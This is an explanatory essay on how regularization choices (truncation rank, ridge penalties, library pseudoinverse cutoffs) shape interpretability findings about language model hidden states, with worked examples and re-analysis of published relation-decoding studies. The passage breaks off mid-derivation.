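# How regularization choices shape what interpreters find inside neural networks

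## Why reading a hidden state can be an ill-posed inverse problem

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation, from which the next layer computes. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, every layer produces a hidden state of 768 numbers for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Interpretability researchers try to work out from these numbers what a network represents and what it does with it. They can record a hidden state exactly, but the numbers are unlabeled, and nobody can tell by looking at them which part has to do with, say, the tense of a verb. Researchers therefore need a mathematical method to interpret them.

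Many of these methods work backwards from a result to what could have produced it. Such problems often have several answers, or one answer that changes greatly when the data change slightly. Researchers usually address this with regularization, a restriction or penalty that makes the problem yield a single stable answer. Their findings then depend on both the network and the regularization, whose influence can be large.

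### Hidden states, logits and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a running vector, the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model uses the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, to turn the vector, now the final hidden state, into a prediction of the next token. This matrix of fixed numbers has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the hidden state (50,257 rows and 768 columns in the smallest GPT-2). To score a token, the model multiplies each number in that token's row by the matching number in the hidden state and adds up the products to get the token's logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) writes the whole step as $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_u \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L))$,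 where $W_u$ is the unembedding matrix, $h_L$ is the hidden state after the last layer, and "norm" is a rescaling just before the multiplication.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the same kind, but researchers add it and the model never uses it. They collect hidden states for which they know some property, such as whether a film review is favourable, and fit weights $w$ so that $w \cdot h$ is close to the right value for each hidden state $h$. If the weights also work on reviews not used in the fitting, the property is linearly decodable from the hidden state.

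### Forward steps and inverse problems

Unembedding and probing both multiply vectors by matrices, but they are different kinds of operation. In the equation $Ax = b$, where $A$ is a known matrix, computing $b$ from $x$ is the forward problem and recovering $x$ from $b$ is the inverse problem. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (Li, 2026) makes the same distinction for econometrics and survey research, where the forward problem is to predict data from a theory and the inverse problem is to infer a theory from data.

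Multiplying a hidden state by $W_U$ is a forward step. It always gives exactly one result, and an error in the hidden state can grow by at most a fixed factor, the most that the matrix stretches any vector. The same is true of projecting a state from a middle layer onto the vocabulary, although the resulting scores may not mean much if the model never sends that layer's state directly to the unembedding.

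Recovering the hidden state from the logits is an inverse problem. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a suitable transformation of the output probabilities alone gives the final hidden state up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix. If this matrix has less than full rank, it maps some directions to zero, and part of the state is lost.

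Probing involves both an inverse problem and a forward step. To fit a probe, researchers stack their hidden states as the rows of a matrix $H$, put the known property values in a vector $y$, and solve the inverse problem $Hw = y$ for the weight vector $w$. Applying the fitted probe to a new hidden state is the forward step. Predicting the property correctly 90% of the time in the forward step does not by itself show that the network keeps the property along the direction $w$, because two very different weight vectors can make almost the same predictions.

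The data are noisy even though the hidden state itself is exact. Labels contain mistakes, samples are finite, and stored numbers have limited precision. Most importantly, the relation between a hidden state and a human concept is seldom exactly linear, and whatever a linear formula misses affects the solution just as measurement error would.

### Hadamard's three conditions

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, working on the equations of physics, set out what a problem needs before its solution can be trusted. In Li's wording, a well-posed problem satisfies three conditions:

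1. **Existence**: the data allow a solution.
2. **Uniqueness**: they determine it unambiguously.
3. **Stability**: a small change in the data produces a small change in the solution.

A problem that fails any of these is ill-posed.

In GPT-2, an arbitrary list of 50,257 logits almost certainly has no hidden state that produces it, because 768 free numbers cannot satisfy 50,257 equations unless the equations happen to be consistent. The standard repair for this failure of existence is to use the least-squares solution, the $x$ that minimizes the squared length of $Ax - b$.

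Fitting a probe with 768 weights to 500 labelled sentences gives fewer equations than unknowns, so some nonzero weight vectors $z$ give exactly zero on every training sentence ($Hz = 0$). These vectors make up the null space of $H$ (Li calls it the kernel), which here has at least 268 dimensions. Adding any multiple of such a $z$ to a working probe does not change its fit to those sentences. The training data therefore provide no basis for choosing between the resulting probes, even though their predictions on a new sentence may differ completely.

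A problem can have a unique answer and still be ill-posed. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies how to find the text that produced a given set of last-layer hidden states. There is a single correct answer only if no two texts give the same states, and Nikolaou and colleagues have proved that this holds for transformers under conditions that GPT-2 meets. However, two texts could still give states that differ so slightly that a little rounding would make them indistinguishable.

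Non-uniqueness also occurs in interpretability outside linear equations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks trained on Boolean functions (rules that take true-or-false inputs) and small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits, or subnetworks, reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this ambiguity as the field's deeper statistical problem and traces it to two sources. The first is underspecification, where many explanations fit the data equally well. It mainly affects probes and other predictive methods, and regularization reduces it by narrowing the set of explanations a method may return. The second is overdetermination, where a network contains several mechanisms, each of which could produce the behaviour alone.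 The paper proposes more targeted intervention on the network in this case, since a penalty would only pick one of the mechanisms.

### Singular values and the condition number

Instability is harder to see than a shortage of equations, but the singular value decomposition makes it visible. Any matrix can be written as $A = USV^T$. This decomposition gives a set of perpendicular input directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and a matching set of perpendicular output directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$. The matrix takes the part of $x$ along $v_i$, multiplies it by a number $s_i \geq 0$, and places the result along $u_i$. The numbers $s_i$ are the singular values, by convention in descending order.

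Undoing the matrix means dividing where it multiplied. Measure how much of the data lies along $u_i$, divide by $s_i$, and lay the result along $v_i$:

$$x = \sum_i \frac{u_i \cdot b}{s_i}\, v_i$$

The difficulty comes from dividing by the singular values $s_i$. A direction with $s_i = 0$ lies in the null space and has no effect on the data. A direction with a tiny $s_i$ has a small effect, and dividing by $s_i$ amplifies any noise along with it.

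The condition number $\kappa$ summarizes the danger. For an invertible matrix it is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. Li proves the standard bound in a few lines. If noise $\delta b$ in the data shifts the solution by $\delta x$, then $\delta x = A^{-1}\delta b$, so the shift is at most $\|\delta b\|$ divided by the smallest singular value. And since $b = Ax$, the length of $b$ is at most the largest singular value times the length of $x$. Putting the two together gives

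$$\frac{\|\delta x\|}{\|x\|} \leq \kappa\, \frac{\|\delta b\|}{\|b\|}$$

When $\kappa = 1000$, a 0.1% error in the data can produce an error as large as the solution itself.

Strictly speaking, a square matrix with no zero singular value always gives a well-posed problem, because by Li's theorem the solution depends continuously on the data. When that dependence is very steep, the precise term is ill-conditioned. But Li also notes that with a large enough $\kappa$ the problem is ill-posed for practical purposes, and numerical analysts use "ill-posed" the same way. Hansen, in *Regularization Tools*, a Matlab package first published in 1994, calls these "discrete ill-posed problems". The looser usage is convenient because the remedies are the same.

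### Three inverses, one formula

The remedies for a small $s_i$ all amount to dividing less trustingly. O'Leary (2005), in *Regularization by Spectral Filtering*, a set of lecture notes on sharpening blurred photographs, puts them into one expression:

$$x_{\text{filt}} = \sum_i \varphi_i\, \frac{u_i \cdot b}{s_i}\, v_i$$

The number $\varphi_i$, between 0 and 1, is the filter factor for direction $i$. The plain inverse has $\varphi_i = 1$ for every direction, so it damps none of them.

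Truncation at rank $k$ sets $\varphi_i = 1$ for the $k$ largest singular values and $\varphi_i = 0$ for the rest, which removes the weak directions from the answer. The pseudoinverse, the usual generalization of the inverse to matrices that have none, is the special case that drops only the directions whose singular value is exactly zero. It gives the shortest least-squares solution because that solution has no component in the null space.

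Ridge regression (numerical analysts call it Tikhonov regularization) looks different at first. It asks for the $x$ that minimizes $\|Ax - b\|^2 + \lambda\|x\|^2$, so that a long solution has to pay for its length. Along singular directions the problem splits into separate one-variable problems. For a single direction with singular value $s$, data $b$ and unknown $x$, the quantity to minimize is $(sx - b)^2 + \lambda x^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $s(sx - b) + \lambda x = 0$, and therefore

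$$x = \frac{sb}{s^2 + \lambda} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda}\cdot\frac{b}{s}$$

Ridge multiplies the plain inverse by a filter factor of $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$. This factor is close to 1 when $s$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\lambda}$, exactly one half when $s = \sqrt{\lambda}$, and close to 0 when $s$ is much smaller. Ridge therefore works like truncation, except that it reduces components gradually as $s$ falls instead of cutting them off at a threshold. Cherab-Inversion's *Theory of inversion problem* derives the same factor through the full matrix algebra.

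The penalty also carries an assumption about the answer. As Boink and Brune (2019), in *Learned SVD*, point out, it corresponds to a prior belief that the solution varies equally in all directions. (A warning for anyone comparing published settings: O'Leary writes the penalty as $\lambda^2$, so a value of 0.1 there is 0.01 in the notation used here.)

### A worked example

Suppose a matrix has singular values 10, 1 and 0.01. If we choose axes along its singular directions, the matrix equation separates into three scalar equations, $10x_1 = b_1$, $x_2 = b_2$ and $0.01x_3 = b_3$. If the true solution is $(1, 1, 1)$, the data without noise would be $(10, 1, 0.01)$. Adding noise of $(0.05, -0.05, 0.05)$, which is the same size in each direction, changes the data to $(10.05, 0.95, 0.06)$.

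| Method | Filter factors | Solution | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inverse | 1, 1, 1 | (1.005, 0.95, 6.0) | 5.00 |
| Truncation at rank 2 | 1, 1, 0 | (1.005, 0.95, 0) | 1.00 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.9999, 0.990, 0.0099 | (1.005, 0.941, 0.059) | 0.94 |

The noise is less than 1% of the length of the data, yet the plain inverse is off by nearly three times the length of the true solution. The condition number is 1000, so the bound allows an error about three times as large as this.

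Suppose the three directions stand for three equally strong features of a network, and a researcher wants to know how strongly each is present. With the plain inverse, the third feature appears six times as strong as either of the others. At rank 2 it appears absent, and ridge estimates it at about 6% of the first. These readings come from the same network and data and differ only in the filter.

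How well a solution fits the data does not show how close it is to the truth. The plain inverse reproduces the noisy data perfectly, the rank-2 solution misses them by 0.06, and the true solution fits worst, missing by 0.087, the length of the noise. The third singular value is so small that the plain inverse and the rank-2 solution differ by 6 in $x_3$ but by only 0.06 in the data they predict, whose first entry is about 10. A probe can likewise score well with almost any values in its weak directions.

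### Invented content and erased content

O'Leary splits the error of any filtered solution into two parts. In each direction,

$$x_{\text{true}} - x_{\text{filt}} = (1-\varphi_i)\,x_{\text{true}} - \varphi_i\,\frac{\text{noise}_i}{s_i}$$

The term with $1 - \varphi_i$ is the regularization error, the part of the true solution that the filter removes. The other term is the perturbation error, the noise that remains in the answer after the division and the filter.

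For interpretability, these become two kinds of artifact, in which a reported finding comes from the reading method's settings. Invented content is structure in the reading that comes from amplified noise, like the 6.0 that the plain inverse gives for the third direction, 5.0 of which is noise. Erased content is structure in the network that the filter has removed, as with the 0 at rank 2. Erased content is probably easier to miss, because people are likely to check a suspiciously large number but may accept a zero as a clean negative result.

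In the third direction, ridge keeps about 1% of the true value and about 1% of the amplified noise, so its reading of 0.059 is still five sixths noise. A filter factor multiplies signal and noise equally, so changing its setting changes how much a direction contributes to the estimate but cannot improve the ratio of signal to noise within that direction.

A setting can still look right by luck. With $\lambda = 0.0005$, the third filter factor is one sixth and ridge returns exactly 1.0 for the third direction, which is correct. If the noise there had the opposite sign, the third data value would be $-0.04$ and the same setting would give $-0.67$, while the plain inverse would give $-4$. Systematic rules exist for choosing $\lambda$ or $k$, each with its own data requirements, but none can recover a signal that the noise has swamped.

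Truncation does little harm when the true solution is small in the weak directions, as is roughly the case with photographs. O'Leary explains that in deblurring, the part of the data that comes from the true image fades along the weaker directions, so the filter removes mostly noise. The three-direction example is different because its true solution is as large in the weakest direction as in the strongest. Whether a hidden state is more like the photograph or the example is an empirical question. Li argues that physical problems are stable because laws such as conservation of energy rule out most wild solutions in advance, and that social science has no comparable laws. Probes seem to resemble social science in this respect, since no known law keeps their weights small in the directions that the data barely reach.

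### Regularization that goes unreported

A paper that mentions no penalty may still contain one. Early stopping is a common case. Suppose someone fits $x$ by gradient descent, starting from zero and repeatedly taking a small step that reduces $\frac{1}{2}\|Ax-b\|^2$. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the solution has the filter factors

$$\varphi_i = 1 - (1 - \eta s_i^2)^t$$

Training fits strong directions before weak ones. In the example, with a step size of $\eta = 0.01$, the first direction is complete after one step and the second is more than 99% complete after 500. The third direction's reading is only 0.06 after 10,000 steps, about what ridge gives with $\lambda = 0.01$, and it needs about 690,000 steps to get halfway to its final value of 6. Stopping after $t$ steps because the loss looks flat therefore has roughly the same effect as choosing a ridge penalty of $1/(\eta t)$.

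A small training set also regularizes. With 500 sentences and 768 weights, $H$ has at most 500 nonzero singular values, so the weights in the remaining directions depend on the software, not the data. NumPy's least-squares routine, `lstsq`, returns the shortest of the equally good solutions, which has zero weight along every direction that the training sentences do not span. Gradient descent converges to the same solution if it starts from zero and runs long enough. It does not if it starts from random weights, because the gradient has no component in the null space and the starting values there never change. The finished probe then keeps its random starting values in at least 268 dimensions, and an interpreter could mistake them for something the probe learned.

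Computed singular values are almost never exactly zero, so every pseudoinverse routine needs a threshold below which it treats them as zero. This threshold determines the truncation rank, and common libraries set it differently. NumPy's `pinv` discards singular values up to $10^{-15}$ times the largest. For that multiplier, PyTorch's `torch.linalg.pinv` and SciPy use the larger dimension of the matrix times machine epsilon, the relative spacing of numbers in the format used. The `pinv` in NVIDIA's NumPy-like library uses $10^{-5}$.

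For small matrices these differences hardly ever matter. An unembedding matrix isn't small. In single precision the machine epsilon is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, and 50,257 rows bring PyTorch's cutoff to 0.6% of the largest singular value. With 256,000 rows it would be 3%. The weakest direction of the worked example sits at 0.1%, so if a matrix the height of GPT-2's unembedding had those singular values, the software would settle whether the third feature existed:

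| Routine | Default relative cutoff (50,257 rows, single precision) | Third direction |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy, `pinv` | $10^{-15}$ | stays |
| NVIDIA, `pinv` | $10^{-5}$ | stays |
| SciPy, `pinv` | 0.006 | goes |
| PyTorch, `pinv` | 0.006 | goes |

Converting the matrix to double precision before the call lowers PyTorch's cutoff to about $10^{-11}$ and restores the direction. NumPy's default cutoff of $10^{-15}$ is far below the rounding error of single-precision numbers, so `pinv` can keep directions that exist only because of rounding and then divide by their tiny singular values. NumPy users can get the size-dependent rule in *linalg.pinv* from the Array API, a shared standard for such libraries, by passing `rtol=None` explicitly, since omitting the argument leaves the default in place.

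Even within one library, the cutoff can depend on the function or the hardware. Since version 2.0, NumPy's `lstsq` has used machine precision times the larger dimension, unlike its `pinv`. Earlier versions of `lstsq` used machine precision alone, so an old script run again today may truncate at a different rank. PyTorch's `torch.linalg.lstsq` applies the size-dependent cutoff on a CPU, but the only method available on an NVIDIA GPU assumes that the matrix has full rank and truncates nothing. PyTorch's developers warn that the default may change again and recommend setting a fixed value. The number of directions that survived the cutoff also belongs in any write-up that interprets the result.

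## Inverting a relation: how many singular directions to keep

Few users notice the truncation rank when a library default sets it. In research on how language models recall facts, the researchers chose the rank themselves, trying many values and testing them on the running model. The best ranks were around a twentieth of the full rank.

### From a fact to a matrix

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied facts that consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". By a transformer's middle layers, the hidden state $s$ at the last token of "Miles Davis" contains much of what the model has learned about him. The model predicts "trumpet" from $o$, the final hidden state at the end of "Miles Davis plays the". With the rest of the prompt fixed, $o$ is a function of $s$, written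 $o = F(s)$. This function is highly nonlinear, but for a single relation a matrix and a constant vector might approximate it well. Hernandez and colleagues call such an approximation a linear relational embedding, after a scheme that Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2001.

They do not train the matrix. They take eight subjects of the relation and compute the Jacobian $J_i$ of $F$ at each one, which is the table of how much every number in $o$ changes per small change in every number in $s$. Then they average:

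$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big), \qquad o \approx \beta W s + b$$

The scale factor $\beta$ corrects for $W$ underestimating how much the output changes from one subject to another. "Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" reports that, for four relations, the actual change was 2.5 to 4.3 times what $W$ predicted, and attributes the gap to the rescaling steps inside the transformer. The paper sets $\beta = 2.25$ for GPT-J, the open model used in most of its experiments, which has 6 billion parameters and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

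The dataset has 47 relations, of which 26 are factual and the rest are linguistic, commonsense or about stereotypes (such as the gender a model associates with an occupation). It holds more than 10,000 subject-object pairs. The researchers kept only the pairs that GPT-J completes correctly, and they repeated each estimate 24 times with a new sample of eight examples each time.

Their first measure, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which $\beta W s + b$ gives the same top token as the full model. It averaged 0.59 and exceeded 0.6 for almost half the relations. It was below 0.06 for the relation between a company and its CEO, although GPT-J itself predicted 69 CEOs correctly.

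### Running the matrix backwards

Faithfulness involves only the forward step. It leaves open whether the model uses the information that $W$ picks out, so Hernandez and colleagues added an intervention test. Suppose Cat Stevens has the output state $o'$, which decodes to "guitar". If the linear approximation is good, then solving $W\,\Delta s = o' - o$ gives the change that would turn Miles Davis into a guitarist as far as this relation is concerned:

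$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

They add $\Delta s$ to the hidden state for Miles Davis, run the rest of the model, and count the edit as a success if "guitar" is now the top prediction. They call the success rate causality.

Here $W^{\dagger}$ is the inverse of $W$ truncated at rank $k$. The full inverse did not work well because, they argue, it "becomes dominated by noisy smaller singular values", which outweigh the meaningful ones. As they increased the rank, edit success and faithfulness both rose at first. Beyond $2^8 = 256$ directions, edit success declined while faithfulness stayed level.

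Testing faithfulness multiplies by the small singular values, while editing divides by them. If two directions have singular values of 2 and 0.02, and the linear approximation is wrong by 0.1 along each, the error shifts the edit by 0.05 in the strong direction and by 5 in the weak one. If the subject's state has a component of 1 along both, leaving out the weak direction changes the forward prediction by only 0.02, which will seldom change the top token.

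The noise is the error from using a slope averaged over eight subjects to approximate a curved function between two others. Checking the linear equation can't detect this error, because the full inverse satisfies that equation best. Hernandez and colleagues could learn that the extra directions did harm only by running GPT-J on the edited state.

The approximation contains $\beta W$, so its inverse should contain $1/\beta$, which would shorten the edit. The paper omits this factor because stronger edits worked better. Truncation can only shorten $\Delta s$, so the extra length may partly compensate for the discarded directions.

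### Tuning for edits or tuning for faithfulness

For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues also had to choose the layer from which to take $s$. They searched over layers and ranks together and kept the pair with the highest edit success. With these settings, relations with high edit success also tended to have high faithfulness, with a correlation of 0.84. When they kept the pair with the highest faithfulness instead, the correlation fell to 0.74.

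The plateau in the rank sweep is probably part of the reason. If faithfulness is the same at rank 256 and at rank 2,000, small fluctuations may determine which rank a search for the highest faithfulness returns, and edits can already work poorly at that rank. A search for the highest edit success doesn't lead to poor faithfulness in the same way, because a rank that is good for editing is also at or near the faithfulness plateau.

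Edit success also depends on the layer, and it falls off at earlier layers than faithfulness does. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that leakage may be a cause. An edit after layer 15, for example, leaves the first 14 layers' states for "Davis" unchanged, and attention can still carry information about the original musician from those states to later tokens. Replacing $s$ with the actual state for Cat Stevens requires no inverse, yet its success rate declines with depth along nearly the same curve. So the decline with depth has little to do with the matrix inversion, unlike the decline with rank.

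The scale factor affects the agreement even more than the search criterion does. They chose $\beta$ to give the best agreement between the two measures. With $\beta = 1$ the correlation is 0.58 and average faithfulness 0.43. The 0.84 is therefore the top of a sweep, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a fixed property of GPT-J. (With 47 relations, a 95% interval around 0.84 runs from about 0.73 to 0.91, so the drop to 0.74 is not much to build on either.)

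The same caution applies to comparing the averages, which were 81% for edit success and 59% for faithfulness. Hernandez and colleagues may be right to conclude that the linear approximation can support an edit even where it doesn't fully capture the computation, but they chose two settings per relation to maximize edit success and none to maximize faithfulness.

### Concept directions from a rank-192 inverse

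Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, turned the inverse into a way of finding directions for concepts such as "located in France". They map the output states for an object back through the truncated inverse, average, and scale the result to length one:

$$v_o \propto \text{mean}\big[W^{\dagger}(o - b)\big]$$

The vector $v_o$ is a linear relational concept. A city is assigned to the country whose vector has the largest dot product with the city's hidden state. An edit subtracts one country's vector and adds another's at every layer, and it counts as a success if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. Hernandez and colleagues used a stricter standard, requiring the new answer to be the most probable in the whole vocabulary.

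They also averaged over all the tokens of the object and took $o$ from a layer before the last, which was layer 21 in Llama2-7b (a model from Meta, also with 4,096-number states). They used rank 192 for every relation. When they varied the rank on Llama2-7b, performance peaked near 200, which discards more than 95% of the directions.

| Method | Llama2-7b accuracy | Llama2-7b causality | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J causality |
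|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational concepts, rank 192 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Same, with first object token and final layer | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average hidden state per object | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

A support vector machine is a standard linear classifier that maximizes the gap between classes. It has its own regularization penalty, which sets the tradeoff between fewer training mistakes and a shorter weight vector. With 4,096 weights and often only a few dozen examples, this penalty could affect the direction considerably. Chanin and colleagues describe the classifier as linear and without a bias term, but they don't give a value for the penalty or mention searching for one. For their own method, they examined the rank and both layers, and they swept the edit strength in steps of 0.005. They describe splitting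 the data only into training and test halves, with no separate set for choosing settings. The table therefore compares a method whose regularization they studied with one whose regularization may be a software default.

It is unknown how much a tuned penalty would close the gap, but the accuracy advantage is less robust than the editing advantage. With the object layer and token of the original method, the accuracy advantage shrinks to 0.01 on Llama2-7b, so most of it comes from the choice of layer. On GPT-J, Chanin and colleagues ran a significance test on each of five random splits, and in one of them the support vector machine was significantly better. The editing advantage was between roughly 10 and 17 percentage points in all ten tests across both models. A direction from the model's own derivatives plausibly has more to do with its output than a direction that merely separates two groups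 of states. Still, isolating what the Jacobian adds would require a comparison with a support vector machine that has a tuned penalty or is restricted to the same 192 directions.

One of their results puzzled them. When they estimated $W$ from a single example, concept vectors worked far better if the example had a different object (accuracy 0.69) than if it had the same one (0.31). They suspect that a different object has a regularizing effect. The algebra points to a simpler reason. With one example $(s_1, o_1)$, the bias is $b = o_1 - W s_1$, and so

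$$W^{\dagger}(o - b) = W^{\dagger}(o - o_1) + W^{\dagger}W s_1$$

If $o$ comes from that same example, the first term is zero, leaving the example's own hidden state projected onto the leading directions of $W$. The inversion then contributes only the choice of those directions. If $o$ is a different object, the first term remains, and it is the only term that maps a difference between objects back into the space of subjects.

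In Chanin's software library for the method, the user passes the rank as an argument. *Basic usage*, a page of its documentation, gives 50 as an example for GPT-2, whose states have 768 numbers, while *Advanced usage* has examples with 200. Someone who copies an example gets a rank that suited another model, but the number is visible in the script.

### A ridge penalty chosen with the answer in hand

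In August 2026 a different kind of inversion turned out to depend on regularization just as heavily. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, test the idea that networks store structured content as tensor product representations. These bind each piece of content (a filler) to a position (a role). For the sequence 2, 1, 7, the filler vector for "2" and the role vector for "first" are multiplied together into a grid of numbers, with one entry for every pair of components, and the grids for all the positions are added up:

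$$E = f_2 r_{\text{1st}}^T + f_1 r_{\text{2nd}}^T + f_7 r_{\text{3rd}}^T$$

Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens. They then fitted filler vectors, role vectors, a matrix $W$ and a bias $b$ so that $W\,\mathrm{vec}(E) + b$ approximated the network's hidden state, where $\mathrm{vec}(E)$ is the grid written as one long list. When they replaced the real state with this approximation, the rest of the network still produced the right sequence 99.97% of the time on average.

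Reading the content back out of a hidden state requires inverting $W$. In most of these networks the hidden state has 256 numbers and the grid has 4,096, so at least 3,840 directions of the grid have no effect on the state under $W$. Making the sizes match doesn't help. In a network with 400-number states and a 20 by 20 grid, $W$ is square and could in principle have an exact inverse. The inverse recovered the grid from the approximation $W\,\mathrm{vec}(E) + b$ but failed on the network's real hidden states, even though they were closely correlated with the approximation. Many singular values of $W$ were close to zero, so the inverse amplified the small gap between the approximation and the real state enough to ruin the answer.

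They therefore inverted $W$ with a ridge penalty and found the right $\lambda$ to be "crucial" for recovering the grid. They offer no principled account of why the regularized inverse works as well as it does. To choose $\lambda$, they took 128 hidden states for which they knew the fillers and roles, and searched between $10^{-12}$ and $10^{12}$ for the value that brought the recovered grids closest to the known ones. The search is ternary. It compares two values, a third and two thirds of the way along the range of exponents, and drops the outer third next to the worse one. About 16 rounds narrow 24 powers of ten to within 10%. (This finds the best value only if the error has a single low point, which is usual for ridge but not certain.)

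Using the known answer to choose $\lambda$ is somewhat circular, but a single number can't encode 128 grids, so the search could hardly have produced the structure if the hidden states did not contain it. From the inverse, Zhang and McCoy built probes that identify the token at a given position without further training. In the simplest type of network, these probes were right at least 93% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. They did worse at some positions in another type, though still far better than chance. At the fifth position of the copying task, for example, they were right 72% of the time, compared with 85% for an ordinary trained probe.

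The search doesn't show that anyone would have found this structure without knowing it beforehand. The labels were used to fit $W$ and the filler and role vectors, and then again to choose the penalty, so the reported recovery is a best case for ridge with this $W$. For a network whose encoding is unknown, the search has nothing to minimize, and a researcher who set $\lambda$ by some other rule might get a poor grid and conclude that the network has no filler-role structure. Hernandez and colleagues had an easier task in this respect, since they could use the model's own output to check whether an edit had worked. If labels exist for some inputs and the aim is to read others from the same network, choosing $\lambda$ on the labelled inputs is ordinary validation.

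Some of Zhang and McCoy's evidence doesn't depend on the penalty $\lambda$. In three language models, they used only the forward map $W$ to predict how hidden states change when one noun replaces another in a simple sentence. They then put the predicted states into the running model and compared their effects with those of the real states. The effects had correlations above 0.999 across layers and token positions. The test was narrow, since the sentences all had the same form, with 77 occupations and 5 verbs.

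### How the original finding stands

Studies from 2025 and 2026 re-examined the forward map of Hernandez and colleagues and mostly confirmed it, but changed how it is interpreted. Three of these studies directly concern relational embeddings, but none inverts $W$, so the evidence for a low-rank inverse still comes from the sweeps in GPT-J and Llama2-7b.

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tried the method on an existing set of word relations designed for testing analogies. In GPT-J, the full approximation reached 95% faithfulness on 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, and 61% on the others. Without the constant vector $b$, the figures were 90% and 40%, so for word forms the matrix alone is nearly as faithful as the full approximation. Their best $\beta$ was 7, three times the value that Hernandez and colleagues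 chose for the same model, so the scale factor evidently depends on the data as well. Xia and Kalita didn't test edits. They cite the earlier correlation to argue that faithful operators should also control the output, but that correlation depended on how Hernandez and colleagues had tuned their settings.

The matrices are also less specific than their names suggest. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) fitted an operator for each relation and applied it to the subjects of all the others. The operators for the gender associated with a character trait, a university degree and an occupation were nearly interchangeable. Christ and colleagues conclude that such an operator extracts a coarse property, like gender or country, whatever the subject is. They also replaced 47 matrices, with 788 million entries in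 total, with a shared structure of under a million entries. It predicted better than the original Jacobian method, which averaged 0.41 in their tests. Hernandez and colleagues reported a much higher average of 0.59 for that method, but only 0.43 without the scaling factor $\beta$. Christ and colleagues write the operator without $\beta$, and they score it against the correct answer instead of the model's own.

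In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, the most recent of the three papers, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) examine why the method works for some relations and fails for others. They found the same wide spread in faithfulness in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for a country's capital to 7.5% for a person's father, and could predict much of it without using the relation. To do so, they averaged Jacobians under the neutral prompt "… is known for" (a variant of the Jacobian lens, a method for reading hidden states as vocabulary) and checked how highly the result ranked the model's answer. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, though only 0.43 in GPT-J. They take this as a sign that linearity has more to do with how readily a subject brings up the answer than with the relation. They note that they chose the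 layer and $\beta$ on the same subjects they scored, so their faithfulness figures are in-sample.

Rohweder and colleagues also found a weakness in the scoring. Both original measures use only the first token of an object. When asked where 91 people studied, OLMo answers "University" for 54 of them, so an operator can be faithful in those cases without distinguishing one university from another. Likewise, an edit from one "University of …" to another could count as a success without changing anything, unless the test excludes such pairs.

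In their last experiment, which matters most for the inverse, they split the approximation into a constant part, the average output state for the relation, and a part that depends on the subject. For 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city, the complete approximation gave 12 correct capitals. It still gave 12 when they kept the constant part for capitals but took the subject-dependent part from the approximation for largest cities. The constant part alone gave none. Much of what makes the operator specific to capitals is therefore in the constant, which cancels in $W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$, so an edit meant to change a country's capital may well change its largest city too. Hernandez and colleagues scored each edit only on the relation in the prompt, so their success rate would not show whether this happened.

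## Regression probes that decode a variable but do not control it

Hernandez and colleagues found their truncation rank by editing hidden states and running the model. Researchers who fit regression probes usually skip that step. They judge a probe by how well it predicts the variable and choose the ridge penalty $\lambda$ by the same measure. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), which used ridge probes to find dates and coordinates in the hidden states of Llama 2, tuned $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the probe to all examples but one, predicts that one, and repeats this for each example. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) does the same, with up to 29 candidate values between $10^{-2}$ and $10^5$.

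*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026), a workshop paper, tested whether editing a hidden state along a regression probe's direction changes the network's output. The unpenalized probes fitted the data best but were the worst at steering the output. Edits along their directions left it almost unchanged, while a ridge probe fitted to the same data could steer it.

### The weight on each direction

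The explanation takes a few lines of algebra. Subtract the mean from the hidden states and from the target, so that the probe needs no constant term. Then describe each hidden state by its coordinates along the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. As in the derivation of the ridge filter, the problem then splits into one for each direction. If $z_j$ is the coordinate of example $j$ along one direction $v$, and $f_j$ is its target value, the weight $w$ on that direction minimizes

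$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\left(\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda\right) = \sum_j z_j f_j$. Dividing by the number of examples $n$ turns the sums into a variance $\sigma_v^2$ and a covariance:

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

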